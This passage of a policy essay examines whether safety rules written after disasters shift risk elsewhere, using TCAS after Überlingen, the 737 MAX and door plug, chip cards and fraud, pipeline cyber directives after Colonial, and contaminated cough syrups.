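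Pilots also lacked clear guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. ICAO's procedures for flight crews left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Its warning never to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction appeared in a volume of mainly technical specifications. One section of the Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres, but another ranked looking outside and following controllers' orders as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The TCAS manufacturer described its product as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reasonable pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. The Boeing's operator had trained its crew more clearly to follow TCAS, including in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had passed a TCAS course but had not practised using it in a simulator.

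The BFU counted the contradictory rules among the systemic causes of the Überlingen collision, alongside the staffing in Zurich. Ordinary testing could miss such a contradiction. An engineer who checked the TCAS units would have found no fault, and neither would an inspector who checked only whether the Tupolev's crew obeyed its controller. Paz imagines a hiring system with the same structure, in which every component passes its audit but the whole still discriminates.

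### The warning from Japan

Almost the same thing had happened in Japan seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller trying to separate two Japan Airlines jets near Yaizu ordered one of them, a Boeing 747, to descend just as TCAS instructed it to climb. The 747's captain could see the other jet, a DC-10, and believed the controller had taken it into account, so he descended. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS and descended as well.

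*Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), a review in EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin, puts the gap between the two aircraft at 130 feet, about twice the height of a 747. They were carrying 677 people. The DC-10's pilots pulled up at the last moment, and the 747's crew pushed further down. The violent movement injured 100 people on the 747, nine seriously. The crews could see each other's aircraft in excellent visibility, whereas the Überlingen aircraft collided on a moonless night.

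The essential facts were public by June 2001. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) described a pilot who began descending on the controller's order and kept descending after the automatic system prompted him to climb. But the final Japanese report came out on 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen. According to Fullbrook (2002), the Japanese investigators asked for international rules giving the collision-avoidance system priority over air traffic control. The BFU made much the same request that October.

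An earlier rule change might have saved the people at Überlingen, but only if ICAO had acted within seventeen months of Yaizu and Russian trainers had then taught the new rule to this crew. Still, Yaizu had revealed the same fault with far less harm, and regulators did not correct it until after the deaths at Überlingen.

### The repair: a rule of priority and a better reversal

After the two accidents, ICAO amended its rules so that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with a controller's order. The only general exception is when following the instruction would endanger the aircraft. TCAS gets priority because it can coordinate both aircraft and its information is more current. The radar picture in Zurich updated every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent first appeared on the controller's screen eight seconds before the collision.

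A rule like this works only if nearly everyone follows it, because each crew relies on the other to comply. In May 2004 the BFU was still asking ICAO to make its documents consistent and to check that crews everywhere responded in the same way. It also asked for the automatic link that would show TCAS instructions to controllers. EUROCONTROL was still reminding pilots of the rule in 2022.

The other repair was to the software. If one crew goes the wrong way, TCAS can in principle reverse both instructions, so that the aircraft told to descend now climbs. The version at Überlingen, version 7.0, could already do this, but only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first instruction, at least four seconds remained, and the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals that would make pilots distrust the system. At Überlingen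 the two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within about 100 feet of each other, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions.

Version 7.1 improves the reversal in what an FAA booklet calls "vertical chase situations", where one aircraft follows the other up or down. It also replaces the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off". *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports many cases in which pilots heard the old instruction and sped up their climb or descent when they should have slowed it.

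The software repair took surprisingly long, given that 71 people had died. Engineers had developed a change to the reversal logic before the accident, and EUROCONTROL's analysis found that it would have produced a reversal in time, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed it. American and European standards bodies agreed on the final version of 7.1 only in March 2008, and European regulators gave airlines until December 2015 to fit it to existing aircraft. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, because everyone has to trust the same software and an error in the repair could also cause collisions. But the first requirement came before the rules for using the system were ready, and the correction after the accident was slow, so the case hardly supports the idea that governments always rush their rules after a disaster.

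### What TCAS prevents

Any assessment of TCAS has to weigh the fault at Überlingen against the collisions the system prevents. Nobody can count those directly, because a crew that follows an instruction and passes safely might have missed the other aircraft anyway. Engineers therefore simulate large numbers of encounters with and without the system and compare the expected collisions. For instance, *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) used an FAA encounter generator to evaluate the newer software.

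ICAO's technical standard uses the same kind of comparison to set minimum requirements. For every 100 collisions expected without the system, no more than this many may remain:

| The other aircraft | Collisions remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Has TCAS, and its crew responds | 4 |
| Has no TCAS | 18 |
| Has TCAS, but its crew does not respond | 32 |

An aircraft with TCAS and an unresponsive crew is more dangerous than one without TCAS, because TCAS units coordinate with each other. Against an aircraft without TCAS, a unit can select whichever direction works and change it freely. Once two units have set opposite directions, both are committed to them, even if one crew is ignoring its instruction. The standard effectively trades this added risk for a much larger reduction in risk when both crews comply.

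If one crew in five does not respond, the expected number of collisions is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 32, or just under 10 out of 100, which is still a reduction of about 90%. The real reduction could be smaller, because these figures are design requirements in a simulated airspace, and because a crew that flies the wrong way, as at Überlingen and Yaizu, is more dangerous than one that does nothing. But the true number of collisions would have to be more than ten times this estimate for TCAS to increase the risk. Überlingen appears to be the only collision between two airliners that both had working TCAS. If the system has prevented even one accident on the scale of Cerritos, where 82 people died, it has saved more people than died at Überlingen, and it would be surprising if it had prevented only one in three decades.

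TCAS still leaves a gap in coverage near the ground. The designers accepted it because filling it would have created another danger: an instruction to descend could fly an aircraft into terrain. They therefore switched avoidance instructions off at low height, below 900 feet for a descending Tupolev according to its manual. In January 2025 a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an army helicopter at around 300 feet, and 67 people died. TCAS did not cause that collision, which happened within the gap.

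### The Boeing 737 MAX: software that answered no accident

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a software system called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

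Boeing added MCAS to help the 737 MAX meet a certification standard, not in response to an accident. The standard requires an aircraft to handle so that a pilot must pull steadily harder on the controls to raise the nose further. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

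We can't tell from the 737 MAX crashes whether rules written after disasters move harm elsewhere, because the certification rules involved were general standards for how an aircraft should handle. One could argue that those rules still displaced some risk, since Boeing wrote dangerous software partly to satisfy them. That may be fair criticism of Boeing's design and the FAA's certification of it.

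The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 responded to the two crashes, focusing on how manufacturers design aircraft and how the FAA approves them. Several of its provisions are closely relevant to MCAS. Manufacturers had to disclose more about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's input. The FAA gained more control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and had to re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots react to failures.

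### The door plug

The next serious failure did not involve software. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously injured. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, held a final hearing on the accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the hearing that, during a factory repair, Boeing workers had removed the four bolts that held the plug and never put them back.

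Boeing's procedures allowed only specialised technicians to open or close door plugs. According to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, none of them was working when someone closed the one that blew out. Nobody had properly documented the work, so the closed plug did not get a quality inspection. That inspection depended on a record from the same people who had skipped the procedure.

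It is plausible that design reforms diverted attention and effort from the factories. After 2019, Congress, the FAA and Boeing were under pressure to fix design certification, and the next failure came from the factory floor. The NTSB also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the FAA had failed to make Boeing deal with "repetitive and systemic nonconformance issues" in its factories, meaning work that did not match the approved design or process.

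The details fit the diversion story less well. There were many signs of trouble on file, where one would expect few if officials and managers had stopped looking at production. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, quoted in California Insider's *Boeing, FAA Share Blame for Door Panel Flying Off*, listed problems in numerous internal audits, employee reports, quality alerts and regulatory compliance issues that she said "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA". People were checking the factories and finding faults, but Boeing and the FAA did not make sure that anyone corrected them.

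A weaker form of diversion remains possible, in which officials had the warnings but were too busy with design reforms to follow them up. Showing this would take evidence that the FAA cut its production inspectors or their hours after 2020 because of the Act. It would also help to know whether production oversight was any better before the crashes. The NTSB blames the blowout on inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and does not trace these to the Act. On this evidence, the door plug blowout exposed a gap in what the Act covered, and critics can fairly say that the Act was too narrow but not that it caused the blowout.

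Calling the Act too narrow needs some qualification, because it also required the FAA to mandate safety management systems for manufacturers, under which a company has to look for its own hazards and show that it is dealing with them. Such a system could have covered missing paperwork and unfinished repairs as readily as flight software. But the FAA did not issue the rule until April 2024, three months after the blowout, and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply, so this part of the Act took effect later than the part written for the known fault. Boeing already had a voluntary system, which did not prevent the blowout, so a legal duty might not have prevented it either.

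After the blowout, the FAA increased its oversight of the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and temporarily capped production there at 38 aircraft a month. If the extra inspectors come from other factories or from design work, those areas could get less attention, which the FAA could check from its staffing records. The NTSB's recommendations are both narrow and broad. Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* lists a redesigned plug for new aircraft and a retrofit for those in service, which would guard against the same accident. It also lists structured training and a system for tracking removed parts, which would apply to any part that workers remove and have to reinstall.

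## Cybersecurity: chip cards after store breaches, and pipeline rules after Colonial

If incident-specific rules lead to substitution anywhere, they should do so with payment cards, because card thieves look for a way around each new safeguard. Central banks and banking associations also count card fraud by type, so we can see which types rose when others fell.

### What a chip stops

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the card number, the expiry date and a security code, which stay the same for every purchase. A thief who reads the stripe once can write the data onto a blank card, and a shop's terminal cannot tell the copy from the original. Some thieves "skim" cards one at a time, with a device hidden in the slot of a cash machine. Others break into a shop's payment system and collect the data from every card customers swipe. Thieves did this at the US retailer Target in late 2013,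 and *Controlling Security Risk and Fraud in Payment Systems* (Sullivan, 2014) reports that the breach exposed 40 million cards.

A card's chip holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a new code for each purchase, which the bank checks. A thief who records the exchange gets only a used code and cannot calculate the next one, so a copied card fails at a chip terminal.

Online buyers type in the card number and expiry date, so the chip isn't used. *Breaking the Target* (2017), an analysis of the 2013 Target breach, calls this the most severe flaw in the chip system. But thieves could use stolen numbers online before chips existed, so most online fraud comes from a coverage gap. Only the extra online fraud by thieves who would otherwise have copied cards counts as displacement.

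### A timetable set before the Target breach

Banks had little reason to issue chip cards until shops had chip terminals, and shops had little reason to buy the terminals until customers had the cards. Card networks responded by changing who pays for fraud. Visa (2011) announced that from 1 October 2015 the loss from a counterfeit card could pass from the issuing bank to the shop's side if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no chip terminal. If both sides had chip equipment, or neither did, the bank would still pay. The other big networks chose the same date. The change was not a mandate, according to EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* (EMV is the chip standard, named for Europay, Mastercard and Visa), so a shop could keep its old terminals and accept the risk.

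Visa's announcement came more than two years before the Target breach. The breach added urgency, and the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* lists concern about data breaches among four main drivers of adoption, alongside the liability date and rising fraud losses. As with TCAS, the disaster sped up an existing remedy, so any faults in the chip rule did not come from haste after the breach.

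The rule was partly a response to fraud moving in from other countries. Visa told FinTech Futures (2014) that counterfeit fraud in the United States rose 300% between 2004 and 2011 as other markets adopted chips, because such fraud tends to move to where protection is weakest. The networks also had warning of where fraud might move next. Before the Target breach, Sullivan used French, Dutch and British experience in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* to predict that chips would push American fraud towards weaker channels.

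### How much fraud moved online in the first year

The best US figures for the switch to chip cards come from *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), a Federal Reserve report based on a survey of the card networks. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Remote fraud, which is mostly online but includes telephone and mail orders, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

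People were also spending more online, so the $0.77 billion fall in shop fraud and the $1.17 billion rise in online fraud don't show that chips caused more fraud than they prevented. Gerdes and colleagues report fraud as a share of spending, so we can work out how much fraud there would have been in 2016 if thieves had taken the same share as in 2015.

| Billions of dollars | 2015 | 2016 at the 2015 fraud rate | 2016 actual | Difference |
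|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | 3.68 | 3.79 | 2.91 | −0.88 |
| Remote fraud | 3.40 | 3.77 | 4.57 | +0.80 |
| All card fraud | 7.07 | 7.57 | 7.48 | −0.09 |

(The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Remote spending grew by about 11%, which accounts for $0.37 billion of the rise in remote fraud. Displacement accounts for at most the other $0.80 billion, unless online fraud rates would have fallen without the chip.

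That seems unlikely, because remote fraud rates had been rising. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed calculated these rates for debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Thieves took 14.3 cents of every $100 in 2013 and 16.9 cents in 2015, an increase of 1.3 cents a year before the chip rule took effect. If the fraud rate on all remote card payments had kept rising at that pace, the trend would explain another $0.3 billion or so and leave about $0.5 billion for displacement. This adjustment is rough because it applies a debit card trend to credit cards as well.

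The data on types of fraud also suggest a figure below $0.80 billion. Counterfeit fraud, which the chip is designed to stop, fell by only $0.43 billion. Thieves who gave up copying cards would have had to steal much more online than they had in shops to account for the whole $0.80 billion.

If displacement was about $0.5 billion, it cancelled a little over half of the $0.88 billion reduction in in-store fraud, leaving a net reduction of about $0.4 billion. If it was the full $0.80 billion, the net reduction was close to zero. Either way, the first-year gain was small next to total card fraud of $7.5 billion. But chips authenticated only about a quarter of in-person spending in 2016, and Gerdes and colleagues warn against inferring much from two years of data.

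Some people in the industry deny that there was any displacement. A fraud expert quoted anonymously in American Banker's *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?* attributes the rise in online fraud to new shopping habits and says the chip had no influence on it. The growth of online shopping is certainly part of the explanation, but it can't explain why the amount thieves took from every $100 spent remotely rose from 15.5 cents in 2015 to 18.7 cents in 2016.

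### The stripe that stayed on the card

Hayashi's longer series gives better reason to doubt that displacement was large. If chips had driven many thieves online, the remote fraud rate should have risen faster after 2015. On the Visa-type networks, it rose by less than 2 cents per $100 between 2015 and 2017, more slowly than in the two years before. On the smaller networks that traditionally require a PIN, it also rose more slowly after 2015, and then fell.

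One encouraging explanation is that American shops and banks already had fairly good tools against online fraud by 2015, whereas countries that adopted chips in the early 2000s did not have them at the time. The other is that American thieves had less reason to move online. In a companion article on in-person fraud, Hayashi shows that counterfeit fraud on the Visa-type networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but was back at 9.1 cents in 2021. In Australia and France it was about 0.1 cents.

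American chip cards still had a magnetic stripe. A thief could copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and when the terminal failed to read the chip, it might accept the stripe instead. Fuel pumps were also vulnerable, because the networks put off the liability date for them until October 2020. Most American credit cards never needed a PIN, so anyone who found or stole one could use it. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on networks like Visa's nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021.

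These results are hard to reconcile with Visa's announcement, reported by SecurityWeek, that counterfeit fraud fell 70% between December 2015 and September 2017 as merchants upgraded. Hayashi's rate fell by about a quarter between 2015 and 2017. The two measures cover different cards and periods, but Visa had promoted the change and ended its comparison before the rate rose again. Judging by Hayashi's figures, the US rule's main weakness was that it left the old method working, and much of the fraud could continue without shifting elsewhere.

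The rule also changed who bore the losses. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a survey of large debit card issuers, reports that banks' share of fraud losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, while merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the merchants' increase to the growth of online sales, where merchants usually pay for fraud. Cardholders' share rose from under 2% to almost 22%. Hayashi found this increase in earlier data but could not establish its cause.

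Cardholders may have benefited when fraud moved online in the early years of chip cards. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) finds that victims' out-of-pocket losses fell between 2014 and 2016, and suggests as one explanation that fraud shifted to online purchases, which banks refund more readily. At the time, a dollar of fraud probably harmed the victim less online than in a store, though this may not be true now that cardholders bear more of the losses.

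### Britain after chip and PIN

Britain adopted chip cards earlier and more completely, requiring a PIN with the chip. The national rollout began in 2004, and the banks' payments association soon said that the change had forced fraudsters online. According to Pinsent Masons (2005), remote card fraud rose by £20.4 million between the first half of 2004 and the first half of 2005, while total card fraud fell by £33.2 million. Other types of card fraud must have fallen by £53.6 million, so even if the entire rise in remote fraud came from fraudsters switching from those other types, it offset less than two-fifths of that fall.

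The longer record combines figures from Electronic Payments International, The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, and the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body.

| UK-issued cards | 2004 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases | £150.8m | £328.4m | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7m | £169.8m | £36.9m | £4.7m |
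| Lost or stolen cards | £114.4m | £54.1m | £96.3m | £109.8m |
| All card fraud per £100 spent | 14p | 12p | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Remote fraud more than doubled in four years. In *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, King (2019) attributes the growth of British online fraud both to criminals turning to it when cards became harder to copy and to people buying more online, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Total fraud rose but fell as a share of spending, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chips merely moved fraud elsewhere.

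The counterfeit figures are better evidence of displacement. Losses fell to £96.8 million in 2005, then climbed to £169.8 million in 2008 because thieves copied the stripes on British cards and used the copies in countries without chips. The losses almost disappeared once those countries, including the United States, adopted chips and left too few places where a copied stripe still worked. Growth in card use might explain the rise in losses, but not the later collapse.

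Australia had a similar problem at home. Its networks shifted liability for shop purchases in 2013 and 2014 but delayed the shift for cash machines until the end of 2016. King reports that counterfeit fraud rose after the shift for shops because thieves could still use copied cards at cash machines. Counterfeit fraud fell sharply in 2017.

### Passcodes and the next way round

The main defense against online fraud is an extra check on the buyer's identity. Under 3D Secure, the bank asks the buyer to confirm the purchase with, for example, a one-time passcode or fingerprint. By 2017, 73% of French merchants supported 3D Secure and it covered 41% of remote payments. King credits these checks for a sharp fall in France's remote fraud rate in 2016 and 2017. Other tools include "tokens", which replace the card number with a substitute, and software that flags unusual purchases. American merchants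 have used 3D Secure less, even though it generally shifts liability for a fraudulent purchase to the bank.

British thieves now get round passcodes by tricking people into handing them over. With the code, a thief can make a purchase or add the victim's card to a digital wallet on the thief's own phone. The consumer organisation Which? judges that the checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly. UK Finance counted 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025, the most ever and more than twice the number in 2016.

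But the average loss fell from £300 to £132 over the same period, so total losses hardly changed. UK Finance credits passcodes and similar checks with reducing the loss per case. Thieves therefore have to defraud more people to steal the same amount. Banks refund almost all of these victims, but each still has to report the fraud and replace a card.

The latest American figures look worse. Among the large debit issuers in the Federal Reserve's survey, fraud losses rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023. Remote purchases made up 54.3% of the losses, lost or stolen cards 22.2% and counterfeits 17.5%. The Federal Reserve correctly says that the mix of card fraud shifted from in-person to remote payments when chips arrived. But if counterfeiting was as common in 2021 as before the chip, most of the rise since 2011 can't be fraud that moved over from counterfeiting.

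### Colonial Pipeline and the first directives

In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. The company's pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the eastern United States. The attack hit Colonial's office network, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Within days, drivers in several states were queuing for petrol.

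The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security, and until then it had relied on voluntary guidelines. It issued its first directive that same month, requiring operators to report cyber incidents and name a person responsible for cybersecurity. A second directive, in July, required what a notice from the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, describes as "an array of cybersecurity measures". It set out specific technical steps and deadlines. Unlike the chip timetable, these were binding rules written within weeks of an incident.

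Pipeline operators objected that the measures suited office networks better than industrial equipment. An office computer can install an update and restart overnight, but the controllers that run a pipeline's pumps and valves work around the clock, often for decades, and updating their software may require the manufacturer's approval and a shutdown. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible for email, but it could leave a control-room operator unable to respond to a surge in pressure. The companies were in effect warning that the new measures could interact badly with existing systems, as happened at Überlingen.

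### The 2022 rewrite

According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the backlash forced TSA to give operators more flexibility. After consulting the industry and the government's cybersecurity agency, TSA reissued the second directive on 21 July 2022, replacing prescriptive measures with "performance-based" ones (TSA, 2022).

The new version is outcome-based, meaning it sets required results and lets operators choose how to achieve them. *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary of the 2025 version by the industrial security company Dragos, lists the main requirements. Operators must identify their critical systems, divide their networks, control access, and monitor continuously for intrusions. If a controller can't be updated safely, the operator can isolate it from other networks instead. Dividing the networks also addresses the weakness at Colonial, where trouble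 on the office network led to a pipeline shutdown.

The directive is partly a management-based rule too, because each operator writes its own implementation plan and must show that it follows the plan. The 2023 revision kept this approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023) explains that the revision also added more detailed duties to test the measures, report on them and keep records. Despite this flexibility, operators still have a lot of paperwork. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* gives TSA's estimate that about 100 operators spend 80,231 hours a year on the required plans and reports, or roughly 800 hours each.

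In early 2026 the rule was still a temporary directive that TSA had renewed every year since 2021. TSA was taking comments until 2 February on a three-year renewal of its authority to collect the plans and reports, so it evidently did not expect the duties to end soon.

### Did the rewrite prevent displacement?

There is little public evidence of what the directives have achieved. Hours of paperwork measure effort rather than results, and much of what operators file is confidential for security reasons, so outsiders can't compare operators' defences before and after. The absence of another shutdown on Colonial's scale would not prove much either, since such shutdowns were very rare before 2021. In a January 2025 notice, the Department of Homeland Security said that the cyber threat to critical infrastructure had only increased since the first directives. This doesn't show that the directives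 failed, because the threat might have grown just as much without them.

Ransomware gangs choose among many thousands of organisations, so better defences at about 100 pipeline operators would hardly change their options. Attackers may have moved from pipelines to less protected targets such as hospitals or water companies, as thieves moved from chip terminals to websites, but any such shift is probably too small to detect.

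Interaction is the more serious possibility, and the rewrite may have helped with it. The operators described a believable way for the 2021 measures to cause an accident, and TSA removed the cause after a year. But there is no public record of an update or a locked account under the first version stopping a pump or causing a leak. The operators also had an interest in looser rules, and some might have won exemptions or missed the deadlines before anything broke. I put more weight on the engineering argument than on the complaints themselves, but it supports only the claim that the rewrite removed a hazard.

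TSA rewrote the measures quickly partly because each directive expires after about a year, so the agency had to reconsider them before it could extend them. ICAO had no such deadline after the near collision over Yaizu. TSA could also check whether the 2021 security changes interrupted any pipelines. Operators have had to report cyber incidents since the first directive, and the agency could compare those reports with maintenance records from 2021 and 2022.

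## Pharmaceuticals: tests for one poison in one ingredient

In 2007 US officials told drug makers to test one ingredient, glycerin, for one poison. Fifteen years later hundreds of children died from poisoned cough syrups, and this time the suspect ingredient was propylene glycol. The record of earlier poisonings points to an explanation other than substitution, even though the change looks like card thieves' move online once chips made cards harder to copy.

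### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the law of 1938

Diethylene glycol is a colourless, sweet industrial chemical used in antifreeze and brake fluid, and it destroys the kidneys. In 1937 an American company used it as the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug for infections. *Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain* (2025), a joint study by UNODC and WHO, the United Nations' crime and health agencies, reports 105 deaths in four weeks. The company's owner paid a fine for adulteration and misbranding.

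Congress responded to this one poisoning with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that every new drug was safe before they sold it. UNODC and WHO list 21 mass poisonings between 1937 and 2019. The Elixir is the only one they place in the United States, apart from contaminated toothpaste found in several countries in 2007.

Approval before sale protects people from a dangerous recipe. In most of the later medicine poisonings, the recipe was safe, but someone had supplied the wrong liquid.

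### Panama and the glycerin test

Children's syrups often contain glycerin, propylene glycol or sorbitol, which are harmless at pharmaceutical grade. Diethylene glycol is poisonous but looks much the same, and it has often been cheaper. In China in 2006, it cost half as much as propylene glycol. A trader can relabel a drum of it and keep the difference in price, and the medicine maker won't notice without a test. Tamper-evident packaging doesn't help, because the poison is already in the syrup when the factory seals the bottle. Traces of diethylene glycol can also form when factories make the genuine ingredients, so most regulators allow up to 0.10%.

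In 2006 a government factory in Panama made cough medicine with glycerin that was 22% diethylene glycol, and 291 people were reported to have died. The glycerin came from a Chinese manufacturer that made only the industrial grade, and it passed through traders in China, Spain and Panama. Two of the traders replaced the previous seller's details with their own on the certificate of analysis, the document that records what a batch contains. The Panamanian broker extended the glycerin's expiry date without testing it, and the factory didn't test it either.

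The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, responded in May 2007 with *Testing of Glycerin for Diethylene Glycol*, which recommends that drug makers test every container of glycerin for the poison and find out who made it and who has handled it since. US regulations already required an identity test for every ingredient. But the standard test for glycerin had two parts, and the first, which uses infrared light, cannot tell glycerin from diethylene glycol, so a maker that ran only that part could approve a drum of the poison as glycerin.

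Unlike guidance of this kind, the official standard for an ingredient is binding. The US Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets those standards, revised the one for glycerin in 2009 at the FDA's request, according to USP's *FAQs* on glycerin. The FDA had asked for a revision of the sorbitol standard that January.

The last paragraph of the 2007 guidance acknowledges past contamination of propylene glycol and advises makers to choose reliable suppliers and secure their shipments. A footnote adds that one of the glycerin tests would also detect the poison in propylene glycol, but the guidance does not recommend using it for that. The FDA therefore knew that propylene glycol could also contain the poison and chose a weaker precaution for it.

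### The deaths of 2022 to 2025

Between July and September 2022, 66 children in The Gambia, most of them under two, died of kidney failure after taking imported syrups. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* (2022) named four products and their stated manufacturer, Maiden Pharmaceuticals of India. Alerts followed for Indonesia in November 2022 and Uzbekistan in January 2023. UNODC and WHO put the deaths at about 200 in Indonesia and 68 in Uzbekistan.

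In Indonesia, a businessman struggling during the pandemic sold drums of ethylene glycol, a related poison, as pharmaceutical propylene glycol. He marked the drums with a multinational company's logo that he had downloaded. A distributor issued certificates of analysis without testing the contents, and six manufacturers made syrup with ingredients like these. In Uzbekistan, someone had paid an official $33,000 to avoid scrutiny of syrups from another Indian company.

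The FDA widened its advice in May 2023. FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023) names five ingredients and adds ethylene glycol as a second poison. It also covers "other high-risk drug components" (those with a history of contamination) and advises similar care with ingredients it does not name. The FDA had no indication that contaminated products from the recent outbreaks had reached the United States.

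On 8 October 2025, India reported diethylene glycol in at least three syrups, according to WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* (2025). The South First's *WHO sounds alarm on toxic Indian cough syrups* (2025) linked the syrups to at least 23 child deaths and reported that India's drug regulator had confirmed no exports.

After the deaths in The Gambia, India tightened its rules by requiring tests on all syrups meant for export. This protected foreign buyers but left the home market much as it was, and the next Indian syrups to kill children were sold there. A gap in coverage is a more likely explanation than displacement, in which manufacturers sell at home what they can no longer export, because a syrup sold in India had already killed 12 children in 2019, before the export rule existed.

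### Did the glycerin test move the poison?

If the 2007 guidance had shifted the poison into propylene glycol, poisonings from contaminated propylene glycol should have been rare before 2007. The list in UNODC and WHO contradicts American Pharmaceutical Review's *Testing of High-Risk Drug Components for Diethylene Glycol and Ethylene Glycol*, which describes propylene glycol as what set the 2022–2023 outbreaks apart from earlier ones.

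| Contaminated ingredient, 1937–2006 | Mass poisonings | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Propylene glycol | 7 | 145, plus an unknown number in Venezuela |
| Glycerin | 3 | 412 |
| Both (Bangladesh, 1990–92) | 1 | 339 |
| Other or unknown | 5 | 118 |

Propylene glycol was the most common route for diethylene glycol into medicines long before anyone recommended testing glycerin for it. Contaminated glycerin had killed more people, mainly in Panama, so it was a reasonable place for the FDA to start. Many poisonings probably went unreported, but glycerin would be the more common route only if a large number of glycerin cases were missing.

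Sellers also benefit from switching ingredients only if buyers test one ingredient and not the other. UNODC and WHO examined eight poisonings since 1995 in detail and found no testing of the ingredients for impurities in seven of them. In the eighth, in China in 2006, the manufacturer ran a basic test on its propylene glycol, got inconsistent results and issued a false certificate, allegedly to keep to its production schedule. A seller doesn't need to avoid a glycerin test to deceive companies like these. Glycerin also remains a risk where tests are lacking. A Pakistani syrup discovered in The Gambia after the 2022 deaths contained 1.86% ethylene glycol, and investigators suspected that the glycerin was the source.

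The FDA wrote its guidance for medicines sold in the United States, and the deaths happened elsewhere. The guidance may have had an indirect influence if exporters became more careful with glycerin to satisfy American customers. That could explain cleaner glycerin, but not why a trader in Indonesia put ethylene glycol in drums labelled as something else.

Prices explain the recent pattern better than evasion of a rule that named only diethylene glycol, since a seller who expects no test has no reason to worry about which poison it detects. Propylene glycol nearly doubled in price by the end of 2021 as the pandemic disrupted supply. By early 2025, diethylene glycol cost almost as much as the pharmaceutical ingredient, while ethylene glycol cost about half as much, and ethylene glycol has become the more common contaminant. Price can't be the whole explanation, though, because UNODC and WHO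 point out that many earlier poisonings had no obvious market shock behind them.

### Rules that nobody enforced

The stronger explanation is weak enforcement. Indonesia's health ministry had set the 0.10% limit in 2020, two years before the deaths. Indian law already required manufacturers to test their ingredients when the 2019 syrup killed 12 children. State regulators had warned the syrup's manufacturer and its sister company at least 16 times about substandard medicines. After the deaths, the manufacturer rebranded the syrup and kept selling it through the sister company. The Gambia had no laboratory to test imports, and India supervised medicines made only for export more lightly than those for its own market.

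The Indonesian and Indian rules covered the poison, but companies ignored them, so these failures are not clear cases of either displacement or a coverage gap. A longer list of ingredients would have changed little in factories that were not testing the ones already listed.

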